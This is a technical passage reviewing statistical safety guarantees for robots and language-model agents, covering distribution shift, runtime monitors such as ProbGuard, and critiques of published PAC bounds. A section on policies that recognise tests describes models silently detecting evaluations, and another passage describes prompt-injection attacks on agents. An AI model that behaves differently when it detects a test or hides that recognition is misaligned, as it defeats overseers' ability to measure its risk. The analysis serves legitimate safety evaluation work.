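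Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use token probabilities to forecast failures at a larger scale. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows a harmful behaviour. They can calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer directly, even if that probability is one in a million and the answer never appears. The zero-failure bound assumes that the only evidence is the outcomes of runs, so it doesn't apply here.

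The forecast is for Q(n), the level that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln(−ln Q(n)) grows linearly with ln n, as extreme value theory suggests, and fit the line to the ten riskiest test queries. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. If Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third at each step, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.002, for Q(10,000) and 10^(−1.78), or 0.017, for Q(100,000).

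They tested this on Claude 3 and 3.5 models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how risky the riskiest query would be in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some were far off, which raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

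The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they can't confirm from their data that the line stays straight that far. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with extrapolating failure rates. The forecasts also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but people who want to misuse a model can adapt their requests to its answers.

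## When deployment differs from the recorded runs

The certificate puts the robot's failure probability below 0.0063, assuming that neither the robot nor the room changes after the 1,000 runs. In practice, operators move robots to new rooms, developers retrain policies, and users learn how a system responds to them. How much of the evidence still applies depends on which part of the chain the change affects.

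### Kinds of change

| Change | Part of the chain affected | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| start states | starting probabilities only | someone sets the robot down beside an obstacle |
| environment | rows of the states where the change acts | extra furniture alters "clear", a slippery floor alters "near" |
| users or opponents | any row they can influence, even during a run | a child steps in front of the robot |
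| updated policy | potentially every row | the retrained robot takes tighter turns |
| safety monitor | rows of the states in which it intervenes | an emergency brake acts in "near" |

New start states are the easiest to handle. If one run in five began in "near", the failure probability would be 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.0085 = 0.0033, provided that a robot placed there behaves like one that drove there.

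A new environment can change a row even if the robot behaves as before in each concrete situation, because the row averages over all the situations in a group. For the robot that speeds up after its first obstacle, the collision risk in "near" is an average of 0.04% for slow approaches and 3% for fast ones, weighted by how often each occurs. In a room where half the approaches are fast, the average rises from 0.67% to 1.5%.

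Retraining changes every row in which the new policy chooses different actions. The new policy may also spend much of its time in states that the old runs barely cover.

A safety monitor can distort the data used to update its own risk estimates. Suppose a monitor brakes whenever the estimated collision risk exceeds 1%, and braking cuts the risk of a fast approach from 3% to 0.2%. An assessor who later relearns the chain from monitored runs will find a risk of 0.2% for fast approaches. A monitor based on that chain would stop braking, and the risk would return to 3%. Recording whether the brake was on separates the two cases, but if the monitor always brakes on fast approaches, the new runs contain no data on fast approaches without braking.

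The opposite mismatch arises when an assessor tests a policy without its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives benchmark results for a language model tested without the system-level safeguards used in deployment. These results describe the model's own behaviour, but not the failure rate of the complete system.

### From changed rows to a changed failure probability

Let p be the transition probabilities during the recorded runs and q those in deployment. For each state i, define

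d(i) = ½ · Σ |q(i → j) − p(i → j)|, summed over all j.

This is the share of probability that has moved to different next states. Let d be its largest value over all states.

Now imagine running the two chains side by side from the same state and giving them the same next state whenever possible. In state i, this works with probability 1 − d(i), so the chains separate with probability at most d at each step and at most T · d within T steps. Until they separate, either both have failed or neither has. Therefore

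|change in the probability of failing within T steps| ≤ T · d.

The bound grows with the length of the run. A shift of 0.001 in each row allows a change of up to 0.01 over ten steps, but over 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1 and does not rule out any change. For runs without a time limit, the assessor can replace T · d with the sum of n(i) · d(i), where n(i) is the average number of visits to state i in a recorded run.

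In the more cluttered room considered earlier, the probability of moving from "clear" to "near" doubles from 0.236 to 0.472, but the failure probability rises by only 0.0035, from 0.002 to 0.0055. A recorded run visits "clear" 1.27 times on average, so the bound on the change in failure probability is 1.27 × 0.236 = 0.30, which is 86 times the actual increase. The earlier bound based on conditioning is worse. It is 2.36, and a probability cannot change by more than 1.

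The general bound is so loose because it treats every diverted move as one that turns a safe run into a failure. In fact, the extra moves lead to "near", from which only 1.16% of runs fail in the new room. The exact change is

x′(start) − x(start) = Σ n(i) · [q(i → j) − p(i → j)] · x′(j), summed over all i and j,

where x′ is the failure probability in deployment. For the robot, this gives 1.27 × 0.236 × 0.0116 = 0.0035.

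The formula also shows how much more sensitive the failure probability is to some rows than to others. Moving 1.2 percentage points of probability in "near" from "finished" to "collision" would raise the failure probability about as much as moving 23.6 points in "clear". But an assessor needs the new transition probabilities to calculate x′, and could use them to solve the new chain directly.

### When recalculation is legitimate

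Recalculating is legitimate if the assessor knows the new values of the changed rows and has good reason to believe the other rows still hold. A short trial in the new room could give a reasonable estimate of how often the robot meets an obstacle. The assessor would learn little from it about the collision risk in "near", and so would have to reuse the estimate from the old room. If the new obstacles stand closer together, that estimate may no longer apply.

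The uncertainty in the old data also carries over to the new estimate. With two collisions in 300 visits, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the collision risk in "near" is 0.0208. Even if the assessor knows the new approach rate exactly, assuming the worst about the remaining moves gives an upper limit of 0.018 on the new failure probability, more than three times the recalculated 0.0055.

Recalculating also relies on the Markov property, which the original count didn't require. For the robot that speeds up after its first obstacle, the four-state chain also predicts 0.0055 in the new room. But the new room has more obstacles, so the robot makes more second and third approaches, all of them fast. A chain that separates slow from fast approaches gives 0.0106, almost twice the prediction.

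After a policy is retrained, the assessor can rarely tell which rows still hold. If the recordings include the actions and their probabilities, the assessor can use importance sampling to reweight the recorded runs for the new policy, as long as the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take. Otherwise, the assessor needs new runs.

### What the confidence level covers

The certificate's 95% confidence level covers sampling error in the 1,000 runs, but not differences between the room where they were recorded and the room where the policy is deployed. A million more runs in the old room would narrow the interval around that room's failure probability, but would not show how much the new room differs.

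To carry a bound b over to deployment, the assessor needs a premise that connects the two distributions. For example, if a share w of deployment runs are of a kind missing from the tests and the rest are like the recorded runs, the failure probability is at most

(1 − w) · b + w.

With b = 0.0063 and w = 5%, this limit is 0.056. If instead no kind of run is more than K times as common in deployment as in testing, the limit is K · b, or 0.019 for K = 3. Both w and K have to come from knowledge about deployment, because the recorded runs contain no information about them.

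Recorded runs can also make a system look worse than it is in deployment. OpenAI built some of its benchmarks around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns in its system card that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

With an adversary, K may have no useful limit. Suppose the robot can't detect glass panels and always collides with them, but panels appear in only 0.2% of runs. Its failure probability is then 0.002, and the assessor's count will be accurate. An adversary can raise that probability to 1 by putting a glass panel in the robot's path on every run.

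An adversary can therefore exploit the states that the recorded runs visited least. For example, only five runs crossed the wet floor, and the upper limit on the collision risk there was 0.52. This matters little while wet floors are rare, but if an adversary can wet the floor, the assessor has to plan for a risk of up to 0.52 in every run.

Adversaries can also try repeatedly. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a language-model agent will read. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in an automated test. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Attackers who learn from each reply could do better. In another test, where attackers adjust their strategy during a conversation, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful at a budget of n attempts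 only if it withstands all n.

### Allowing for change in the intervals

An assessor can decide in advance which changes a certificate should cover and widen the transition intervals to include them. The existing interval for moving from "clear" to "near" ends at 0.2606, far below the doubled rate of 0.472.

If the assessor allows any approach rate up to 0.5 and keeps the limit of 0.0208 on the collision risk in "near", the highest failure probability in the resulting interval chain is 0.020. This bound holds even if the room changes within these limits during a run, because the solver assumes the worst permitted probabilities at every step. If a slippery floor could also double the collision risk, the bound rises to 0.040.

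This assumes that the true probabilities stay within the widened intervals. Nothing in the old runs supports the figure of 0.5, so the assessor has to justify it from floor plans, site visits or similar evidence.

Another option is to record runs in several environments and merge the intervals, taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit for each transition. If the approach rate is between 0.21 and 0.26 in one room and between 0.43 and 0.52 in another, the merged interval is 0.21 to 0.52. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker use this method to compute cautious policies in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. Because merged intervals, like other interval models, can be too pessimistic, the paper bases its guarantee on a method that doesn't merge the environments.

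### Guarantees for a population of environments

Many systems will work in environments that vary within a recognisable population, such as a drone that flies in different winds from day to day. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) computes a policy from a finite sample of such environments and aims for good performance in unseen ones. Schnitzer and colleagues provide a guarantee for the harder case in which even the sampled environments are known only through recorded runs:

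1. Sample environments independently from the population and divide them into a training set and a verification set.
2. Choose a policy using the training set.
3. Record runs of that policy in each verification environment, learn an interval model, and calculate a lower limit on the probability of success.
4. Take the lowest of these limits as the guaranteed performance, and bound the share of new environments in which the true performance would be worse.

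To see where the bound in the last step comes from, suppose the assessor knew the exact performance in each of N sampled environments. The chance that none of them falls in the worst-performing share ε of the population is (1 − ε)^N. For 300 environments and 99% confidence, setting this equal to 0.01 gives ε = 0.015.

The assessor has only lower limits, each of which is wrong with probability at most 0.0001. The theorem therefore lets the assessor allow for a few of the 300 limits being wrong, which makes ε larger. The published value of 0.027 is about what the theorem gives when the assessor allows for two wrong limits. Allowing for only one is also valid and gives 0.022.

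Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks, with up to a million runs in each environment. For the drone, the guaranteed probability of completing its task was 0.7100, and the true probability in the worst sampled environment was 0.7110. With 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new environments would give a probability below 0.7100, and the measured share was 0.3%. An assessor can get a higher guarantee by ignoring the worst few sampled environments, but this raises the bound on the share of new environments that fall below the guarantee, to 5.2% when ignoring five and 7.5% when ignoring ten.

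The guarantee requires the sampled environments to be drawn independently from the same population as those where the policy will be deployed. Flights recorded only in summer don't support a guarantee for winter. Schnitzer and colleagues also assume that the same transitions are possible in every environment. An assessor can avoid this assumption by counting successes in each environment instead of learning a model.

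Even a small share of bad environments matters when failures should be rare. Suppose an assessor tests the robot in 300 rooms and finds an upper limit on the failure probability of 0.0063 or less in each. Up to 2.7% of new rooms could still have a much higher failure probability, so the failure probability in a randomly chosen new room could be as high as about 0.033. Reducing the 2.7% to 0.1% would require testing at least 4,600 rooms.

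An assessor who needs only the average over rooms can get a much lower limit by recording one run in each of 1,000 randomly chosen rooms. Two collisions would then give an upper limit of 0.0063 on the probability of a collision during one run in a new random room. But this average could include a few rooms where the robot collides constantly, which matters if each robot stays in one room for years.

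### Detecting a change and relearning

An operator can watch for changes and update the model instead of covering every possible change in advance. Delgrange proposes verifying continually by comparing the learned model with the real environment. If the estimated safety margin became too small, the verifier could reject risky policy updates, request more data or refine the model. A calculation for the robot shows which changes such a system could detect quickly.

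Suppose the operator wants to know whether the approach rate has doubled from 0.236 to 0.472. The operator can keep a score that starts at 1, doubles each time "clear" leads to "near", and is multiplied by 0.69 each time "clear" leads to "finished". If the rate is unchanged, the score stays at 1 on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.001. If the rate has been 0.472 since the first deployment run, the score typically reaches 1,000 after about 50 visits to "clear", or 30 runs.

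If the change might come later, the operator has to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Otherwise, a long period without change would leave the score so close to zero that a later change would take much longer to detect. With resets, false alarms can occur in the long run, on average at most once in 1,000 visits.

A doubling of the collision risk in "near", from 0.67% to 1.33%, is much harder to detect. Detecting it with the same kind of score would take about 2,700 visits to "near", or 9,000 runs. By then, the robot would have had about 35 collisions. Change detection works well for frequent transitions, but it may flag a change in a rare, dangerous one only after many failures.

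After an alarm, the old certificate no longer applies. If the robot had completed 30 runs without a collision since the change, those runs alone could only bring the upper limit on the collision probability down to 0.095. The operator can combine them with the old counts for "near" only if there is evidence that the collision risk there hasn't changed. Each new certificate also needs its own share of δ.

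### Conformal prediction under bounded shift

Conformal prediction sets a threshold for a future run by ranking recorded runs. Suppose an assessor measures how close the robot came to an obstacle in each of 999 runs and takes the tenth smallest distance as the threshold. If the next run comes from the same distribution and is independent of the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the probability that it comes closer than the threshold is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. This requires no Markov property or model of the room. The 1% bound applies to the average over possible sets of recorded runs, so the probability for a particular set can be higher.

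The method can allow for a limited change in conditions. Let ρ be the most that the change alters the probability of any event in a run. The chance of crossing the threshold in deployment is then at most 1% + ρ. If ρ is 0.04, this bound is 5%.

This approach has the same difficulty as the general bound on row differences. In the room with twice as many approaches, ρ is at least 0.236, because the first move alone differs by that much, so the guarantee is no better than 24.6%. To certify a failure probability near 0.002, the assessor would have to justify a ρ below 0.002 without relying on the calibration runs. A guarantee that allows for a bounded shift is therefore more useful for common events, such as coming within half a metre of an obstacle, than for rare collisions.

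### Policies that recognise a test

A language model may be able to tell from its input that someone is testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) mentions in its highlights more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this finding and adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, including when it didn't say so.

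For an assessor, this is a sampling problem. If the policy behaves differently when it recognises a test, recognition is part of its state, and the test runs contain too much of one state and too little of the other. Suppose the policy recognises a share r of test runs and never mistakes real use for a test. If 1,000 test runs contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure probability in all test runs is about 0.003. All of that probability could belong to the unrecognised runs, so the limit for real use is

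0.003 / (1 − r).

This limit is 0.03 if the policy recognises 90% of the tests and 0.3 if it recognises 99%. At 99.7%, the limit reaches 1, because the policy would fail to recognise only three of the 1,000 runs on average and could recognise them all. More runs help only if the policy fails to recognise some of them.

Recognition doesn't necessarily change how often a policy fails. If the assessor can identify the runs in which recognition occurred, comparing failure rates between those runs and the rest would provide some evidence of whether it does. Silent recognition prevents this comparison, because the assessor may count a recognised run among the rest.

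An assessor can also check how easy the tests are to recognise by training a classifier to tell test inputs from real-use inputs, using an equal mix of the two. If the classifier is right 60% of the time on new inputs, the difference ρ between the two distributions is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Accuracy near 50% would be encouraging but would not put an upper limit on ρ, because the policy might notice a clue that the classifier missed.

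Making tests more like real use reduces the problem. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than invented scenarios are, but a simulation may still contain clues that it is a test. Runs sampled at random from deployment avoid this problem, but any failures among them have real consequences, so the operator needs a way to limit the damage while collecting them.

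## Checking two published guarantees

ProbGuard is a monitor that intervenes before a deployed agent does harm, and Wang and Wei support it with a PAC guarantee for the learned chain. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) also offers a PAC guarantee for a model built from recorded runs, but uses the model to look for failures before deployment. Both systems produced useful experimental results, but neither guarantee adds much to them.

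### ProbGuard's warnings and interventions

ProbGuard halts the agent or adds a risk warning to its prompt when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. In the 2026 version, Wang and Wei tested it in simulation on the driving system Apollo and on a household agent that runs on the language model GPT-4o-mini. They learned each chain from only 30 runs.

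The driving tests used seven scenarios that end in a collision or a broken traffic law, and ProbGuard warned before every violation. The tests also included safe runs from six scenarios to count false alarms.

| Threshold θ | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
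| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The warning of 38.66 seconds comes from a setting that raised an alarm on every safe run. An alarm that always sounded at the start would give even longer warnings. The results at θ = 0.3 are more informative. Four of the seven warnings came more than six seconds ahead, with no false alarms. The other three came less than a second ahead. The shortest was 0.01 seconds, which is less than the 0.1 seconds ProbGuard needs to calculate a risk.

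Wang and Wei compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close signals such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. With θ = 0.3 and REDriver at its most sensitive setting, ProbGuard warned earlier in two scenarios, REDriver warned earlier in three, and they tied in two. The comparison includes no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so it doesn't show which monitor is better.

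The ProbGuard paper also calls its probabilities well calibrated, meaning that violations happen about as often as predicted. The false alarms make this doubtful. If the estimates were right, more than half of the runs with an alarm at θ = 0.5 would end in a violation. Since 75% of safe runs had an alarm, at least 43% of all runs would have to end in a violation. That may be true of scenarios designed to provoke violations, but not of ordinary driving.

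Wang and Wei measured how often the household agent broke a safety rule and how often it completed its task. The last column assumes that no run did both.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0% |
| halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 22% |
| halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 38% |
| halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74% |
| halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 87% |
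| re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 38% |

Any monitor that stops most runs will prevent many violations. Stopping 87% of runs at random would leave about 5.3% unsafe and 7.7% completed. ProbGuard left half as many unsafe runs and more completed ones than random stopping would, so its risk estimates helped select which runs to stop. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard's result is close to that of random stopping, which would leave 31.7% unsafe and 46.4% completed.

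Re-prompting worked better than halting for most purposes, cutting unsafe runs by about two thirds while keeping about four fifths of the completed tasks. The chain can't predict this result, because Wang and Wei learned the chain from runs without warnings in the prompt. But these figures are the best evidence for ProbGuard, because they come from direct counts with the monitor switched on and don't depend on the Markov property or a PAC guarantee.

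### Thirty runs and the number required

Wang and Wei calculate how many runs their guarantees would require for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The conditioning factor is how much errors in transitions can grow.

| Application | Guarantee | Conditioning factor | Runs required | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| household | all CTL properties | 1 to 481 | 530 to 100,000 | 30 |
| driving | all CTL properties | 10⁷ to 10⁸ | impractical | 30 |
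| driving | one property | not needed | 185 to 1,016 | 30 |

ProbGuard states that 30 runs are too few for certification, so its theorem doesn't certify any of the models in its experiments. By Okamoto's bound, 30 runs give a margin of 0.25 for the single probability of failure from the start of a run. The experiments were meant to find out whether the monitor is useful with little data. ProbGuard also acknowledges that the guarantee excludes errors from a poor choice of abstract states.

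The factor in the driving example is so large because the car stays in the same abstract state from one control cycle to the next with probability above 99.9%, while moves between states have probabilities below 10⁻⁵. Even with a factor of 10⁷, the formula requires at least 5.6 × 10¹⁵ visits to each state. At ten cycles a second, collecting that many visits to one state would take about 18 million years. Wang and Wei therefore settle for a guarantee on a single property.

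The household figures seem too low. For a factor of 481, the formula requires at least 12.9 million visits to every state. With 100,000 runs, the agent would have to visit each state about 129 times per run on average, which is implausible for short household tasks. The driving figures above 185, by contrast, are higher than necessary, because the theorem for one property never requires more than 185 runs at these settings.

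A margin of 0.1 is also very wide for this use. At θ = 0.9, the monitor permits a violation probability of up to 0.1, so with this margin a state with a true violation probability of 0.2 could appear acceptable even if the guarantee held.

### Whether the theorems fit the algorithm

The guarantee for all CTL properties requires enough visits to every state of the true chain. ProbGuard's stopping test checks only the states that appear in the recorded runs. Suppose one run in 1,000 enters a dangerous state. After 530 runs, there is a 59% chance that the state hasn't appeared, and the test can pass without it. Missing the state would barely affect the failure probability estimated from the starting state, but the monitor would have no estimate when the agent entered the missing state. ProbGuard's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the learned and true chains have the same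 set of states.

The smoothing doesn't match the theorem either. ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every permitted transition, whereas the theorem requires an amount that depends on the number of visits and keeps the smoothing error in each row below ε/10. Suppose a state has three permitted successors and all 80 recorded visits led to the same one. Adding 1 to each count changes the row by a total of 0.048, but the theorem's limit is 0.01 when ε is 0.1. With more visits, the change can fall below the limit.

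A more serious difficulty is that the theorem requires the permitted transitions to be exactly those the agent makes with positive probability, whereas an expert's rules permit any transition that makes sense. Suppose the agent always stays in the living room once it gets there, but the rules also permit a return to the kitchen, where it might break a safety rule. After n visits without a return, smoothing gives the return a probability of 1/(n + 2). With no time limit, the learned chain is then certain to return eventually, so it predicts a risk that doesn't exist.

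In this example, the stopping test would also never pass. The conditioning factor is at least n + 2, so the required number of visits grows with the square of n and always exceeds the actual number. With the theorem's own smoothing, the estimated probability of a return would settle near 0.0025, and the test could pass after about nine million visits. The predicted risk would still be wrong, because the theorem assumes that every permitted transition can happen.

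ProbGuard's formula for the required visits also puts the maximum over successors in the wrong place, as in Sun and colleagues' income example. At ε = 0.1, this can make the requirement as low as a quarter of the correct number. The proof uses the correct version but accounts for conditioning twice, so it requires visits in proportion to the fourth power of the conditioning factor instead of the square. It therefore assumes a much stricter test than the algorithm applies.

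For driving, the simpler guarantee covers the probability of failing from the start of a run, but the monitor needs the probability from the car's current state. The proof in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, the source of both theorems, rearranges the recorded runs into an equivalent set, and the paper warns that the result for intermediate states doesn't generally hold for the original runs. The simpler guarantee allows very large errors later in a run. If fewer than one run in ten reaches some state, the chain could give a failure probability of 0 from that state when the true value is 1, and its estimate from the start could still be within 0.1 of the true value.

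Traffic rules with deadlines raise another problem. One rule gives the car 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, to stop for a yellow light. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the chain to track the time remaining, but the countdown doesn't affect the car's transition probabilities. In the chain, a car that has been braking for five seconds is no more likely to stop in the next cycle than one that has just begun. If a state repeats with probability 0.999, the chain gives a 9.5% chance of leaving it within 100 cycles, even if the real car always stays for exactly 1,000 cycles. To have the Markov property, the states would have to record how long the car has been braking, or at least its speed in enough detail.

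### A policy graph and a guided search

Le and colleagues studied policies for two simulated navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and for an insulin-dosing task. Their method starts with offline (previously recorded) runs. CAPS, a program for summarising policies, groups similar states and estimates the transitions between groups. The result is a graph with readable descriptions, such as "near the start".

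A neural network called a risk critic predicts the future safety cost of an action, and groups with a high predicted cost count as unsafe. Storm then checks whether the policy reaches its goal without entering an unsafe group with at least a required probability, such as 0.95. If Storm reports no violation, a guided search follows:

1. Start from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk.
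2. Measure how unfamiliar the state and the policy's action are by comparing the outputs of five neural networks. Large disagreement suggests that the recorded runs contain little similar data.
3. If the state is familiar, alter it in a direction that increases the error in the policy's own value estimates. Repeat this up to a set limit.
4. Record a violation if the critic's predicted cost exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, take the action and return to step 2.

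In the experiments, Le and colleagues ran the search even when Storm had already found a violation. Storm found 5 to 11 violations per task. With a budget of 100 episodes, the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than either of two competing search methods. In every task, it found its first violation in the first episode.

Storm's violations are paths in the graph, while the search's violations are points where the critic's prediction crossed the threshold. The search ends each episode at its first violation, so a count of 94 means that nearly every episode reached such a point. This count doesn't measure how often the policy fails in ordinary runs, because the search begins in the riskiest recorded states and changes them. Some of the 94 violations may not have involved a collision, since a high prediction is enough to count.

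### Whether the violations are real

Step 3 changes the numbers that describe a state without checking whether any run could produce the result, so some altered states may be impossible to reach. In the insulin task, a state includes current and past glucose levels, so the search could create a combination that no patient would have. The published algorithm also lacks a step that moves the simulator into the altered state. As written, it chooses an action for the altered state and then applies that action in the simulator, which may still be in the original state.

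Le and colleagues treat distance from the recorded runs as a sign that the search has found new kinds of failure. In the insulin task, the average distance was above 49, and it rose to 534 when they allowed up to 20 alterations at a time. The average distance was 5.8 for DRLFuzz, a competing method that found more violations in this task. But states that the policy can never reach would also be far from the recorded runs.

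To confirm a violation, an engineer could run the unaltered policy from a normal start state and see whether it reaches the reported situation and causes actual harm. This may take many runs if the failure is rare. A situation the policy never reaches by itself doesn't contribute to the failure probability in normal runs.

The violations that Storm finds also need confirmation. Le and colleagues write that when Storm finds one, "we conclude with certainty that the policy is unsafe". But a graph with grouped states can join the beginning of one run to the end of another, as the four-state chain did for the robot that slows down after its first obstacle. The critic can also label a harmless group as unsafe.

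Sampling error matters as well, because the requirement concerns a probability. If the required success probability is 0.95, a path to an unsafe group with probability 0.001 doesn't break the requirement unless the total failure probability exceeds 0.05. If 7 of 100 recorded runs failed, the exact 95% interval for the failure probability is 0.029 to 0.139. The interval extends below 0.05, so the policy might still meet the requirement.

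Le and colleagues next added a safety shield, which switches to a more cautious policy when the critic predicts too much risk. Storm then found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. Le and colleagues conclude that a shielded policy can pass the model checker and still be unsafe. This result would demonstrate the graph's limits well if the remaining violations were real.

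The experiment can't establish that, because the same critic labels the graph, controls the shield and determines which search results count as violations. All three parts can miss a danger that the critic fails to detect, and the 63 and 57 may include harmless situations if the critic overestimates danger. Counting actual collisions in ordinary runs would avoid this problem. For example, 100 runs of the shielded policy without a collision would give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.03 on its failure probability.

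Le and colleagues also replaced CAPS with K-means, a standard clustering method, while keeping a similar number of groups. The result changed for the same policies:

| Task | Groups that match the policy's action, CAPS | Groups that match, K-means | Storm's violations with K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation2 | over 83% | 60% | 2 |
| Maze | 51% | 36% | 0 |
| insulin dosing | 37% | 25% | 0 |

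CAPS preserves the policy's choices better, but even its insulin graph has the wrong action for most groups. The larger number of violations isn't evidence of accuracy unless someone confirms them. In Maze and the insulin task, the policy would pass Storm's check with one grouping of states and fail with the other.

### Three premises of the PAC theorem

Le and colleagues state a theorem about the whole method, with three premises:

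1. Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a group that the method has flagged as high-risk.
2. The critic's predictions are within ε_r of the true expected cost for every possible state and action.
3. The five networks recognise situations unlike the recorded data, and fail to do so with probability at most δ.

The conclusion is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no unsafe run of the policy goes undetected.

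The first premise already contains most of this conclusion. If every unsafe run is in the graph or begins in a flagged group, the graph and the flagged groups already show where to look for every failure. But recorded runs can miss important transitions, which is the reason Le and colleagues give for adding the search. If the robot's 1,000 runs missed the open stairwell, the graph would contain no sign of it, and the premise would be false without the assessor knowing.

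The second premise covers every state and action, including those without any data, so low error on recorded transitions can't establish it. The third premise supplies the δ in the conclusion, so the theorem doesn't calculate a confidence level from the number of runs. An assessor would have to show separately that the networks fail as rarely as δ requires in situations missing from the data.

The theorem puts no condition on the number of episodes, but even if all three premises were true, a search with a limited number of episodes might not find a failure. If a flagged state leads to a failure once in 10,000 runs, a search that starts 100 ordinary runs there would find the failure only about 1% of the time.

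Its formula also requires the method to find every unsafe run, and a task with continuous positions can have infinitely many. A search that records at most one per episode can't find them all in 100 episodes. Guaranteeing that the search finds at least one unsafe run, if any exist, would be more realistic, but would still require a lower bound on how often the search encounters one.

### A system that tests its own model

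Researchers have built several other systems of this kind for language-model agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes ProbGuard as an example of probabilistic model checking. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani proposes to observe an agent while it works and continuously estimate its probability of failure. *ATLAS* (2026) criticises AgentGuard's reliance on manual abstraction and uses a language model to help group the states.

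*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces TraceToChain, which, unlike ProbGuard, checks whether a Markov chain fits the recorded runs. TraceToChain clusters an agent's steps automatically and learns a chain that ends in either success or failure. It then compares this chain with one whose transitions also depend on the previous state. The test subtracts twice the improvement in log-likelihood from twice the number of extra parameters, and a positive result favours the simpler chain.

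A second check, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of the number of steps runs take to finish. TraceToChain also provides intervals from a Bayesian calculation and from resampling whole runs. If either check fails, the paper advises dividing the data into more uniform groups before combining transition counts.

For each of seven simulated agent frameworks, the paper learned a chain from half of the runs and tested it on the other half. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 0.053, and all seven chains passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This is better evidence that the chains fit than either ProbGuard or Le and colleagues provide. But the runs came from controlled simulations, and the paper leaves tests on SWE-bench and τ-bench, two benchmarks for real agents, to future work.

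The checks are also much too insensitive for rare failures. An error of 0.053 is 26 times the robot's failure probability. With 1,000 runs in each half, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would normally detect only gaps above about 0.06. The robot that speeds up after its first obstacle would also pass the memory test, because that test looks back only one state. TraceToChain also adds 1 to every count, which doubles the robot's estimated failure probability.

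Two other approaches avoid learning the whole chain from runs. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* starts from a specified environment and fixes the random seeds so the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The result therefore applies to those fixed answers, not to a model that samples freely.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives upper limits on the probability that an agent breaks a security policy when the detectors that enforce the policy can make mistakes. The calculation doesn't assume that these mistakes are independent, so the limits hold even if several detectors tend to miss the same leak. The limits can be wrong, however, if the error rates used to calculate them are wrong.

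### Questions to ask about a guarantee

1. **Which policy produced the runs?** The model, prompt, sampling settings and safeguards should match those in use. Adding a monitor or changing a prompt can create a different policy.
2. **What counted as a failure?** A collision in a simulator is stronger evidence than a neural network's prediction that one is likely.
3. **How many runs did the researchers use, and how many does their theorem require?** The comparison should use the number of visits to each state if that is what the theorem requires.
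4. **Is the margin smaller than the risk that matters?** A margin of 0.1 can't show that a failure probability is below 0.01.
5. **Where does the guarantee apply?** A bound from the start of a run doesn't cover a monitor's estimates later on.
6. **Did anyone test the states on new runs?** The test should include the rare failures and any known differences, such as speed, that could change the risk within a state.
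7. **How does the model treat states and transitions that never appeared?** If it relies on a list of possible transitions, someone has to justify both what the list includes and what it leaves out.
8. **Which premises can the data test?** A premise about every possible situation needs support from outside the recorded runs.
9. **Can the policy reproduce the reported failures?** A replay should begin from a normal start state and use the real definition of harm.
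10. **What would a simple count show?** If a count of complete runs gives a tighter bound on the same failure probability, the learned chain needs another purpose, such as monitoring.
11. **What could change after deployment?** A bound needs an explicit allowance for new environments, users and versions of the policy, or new runs after each change.
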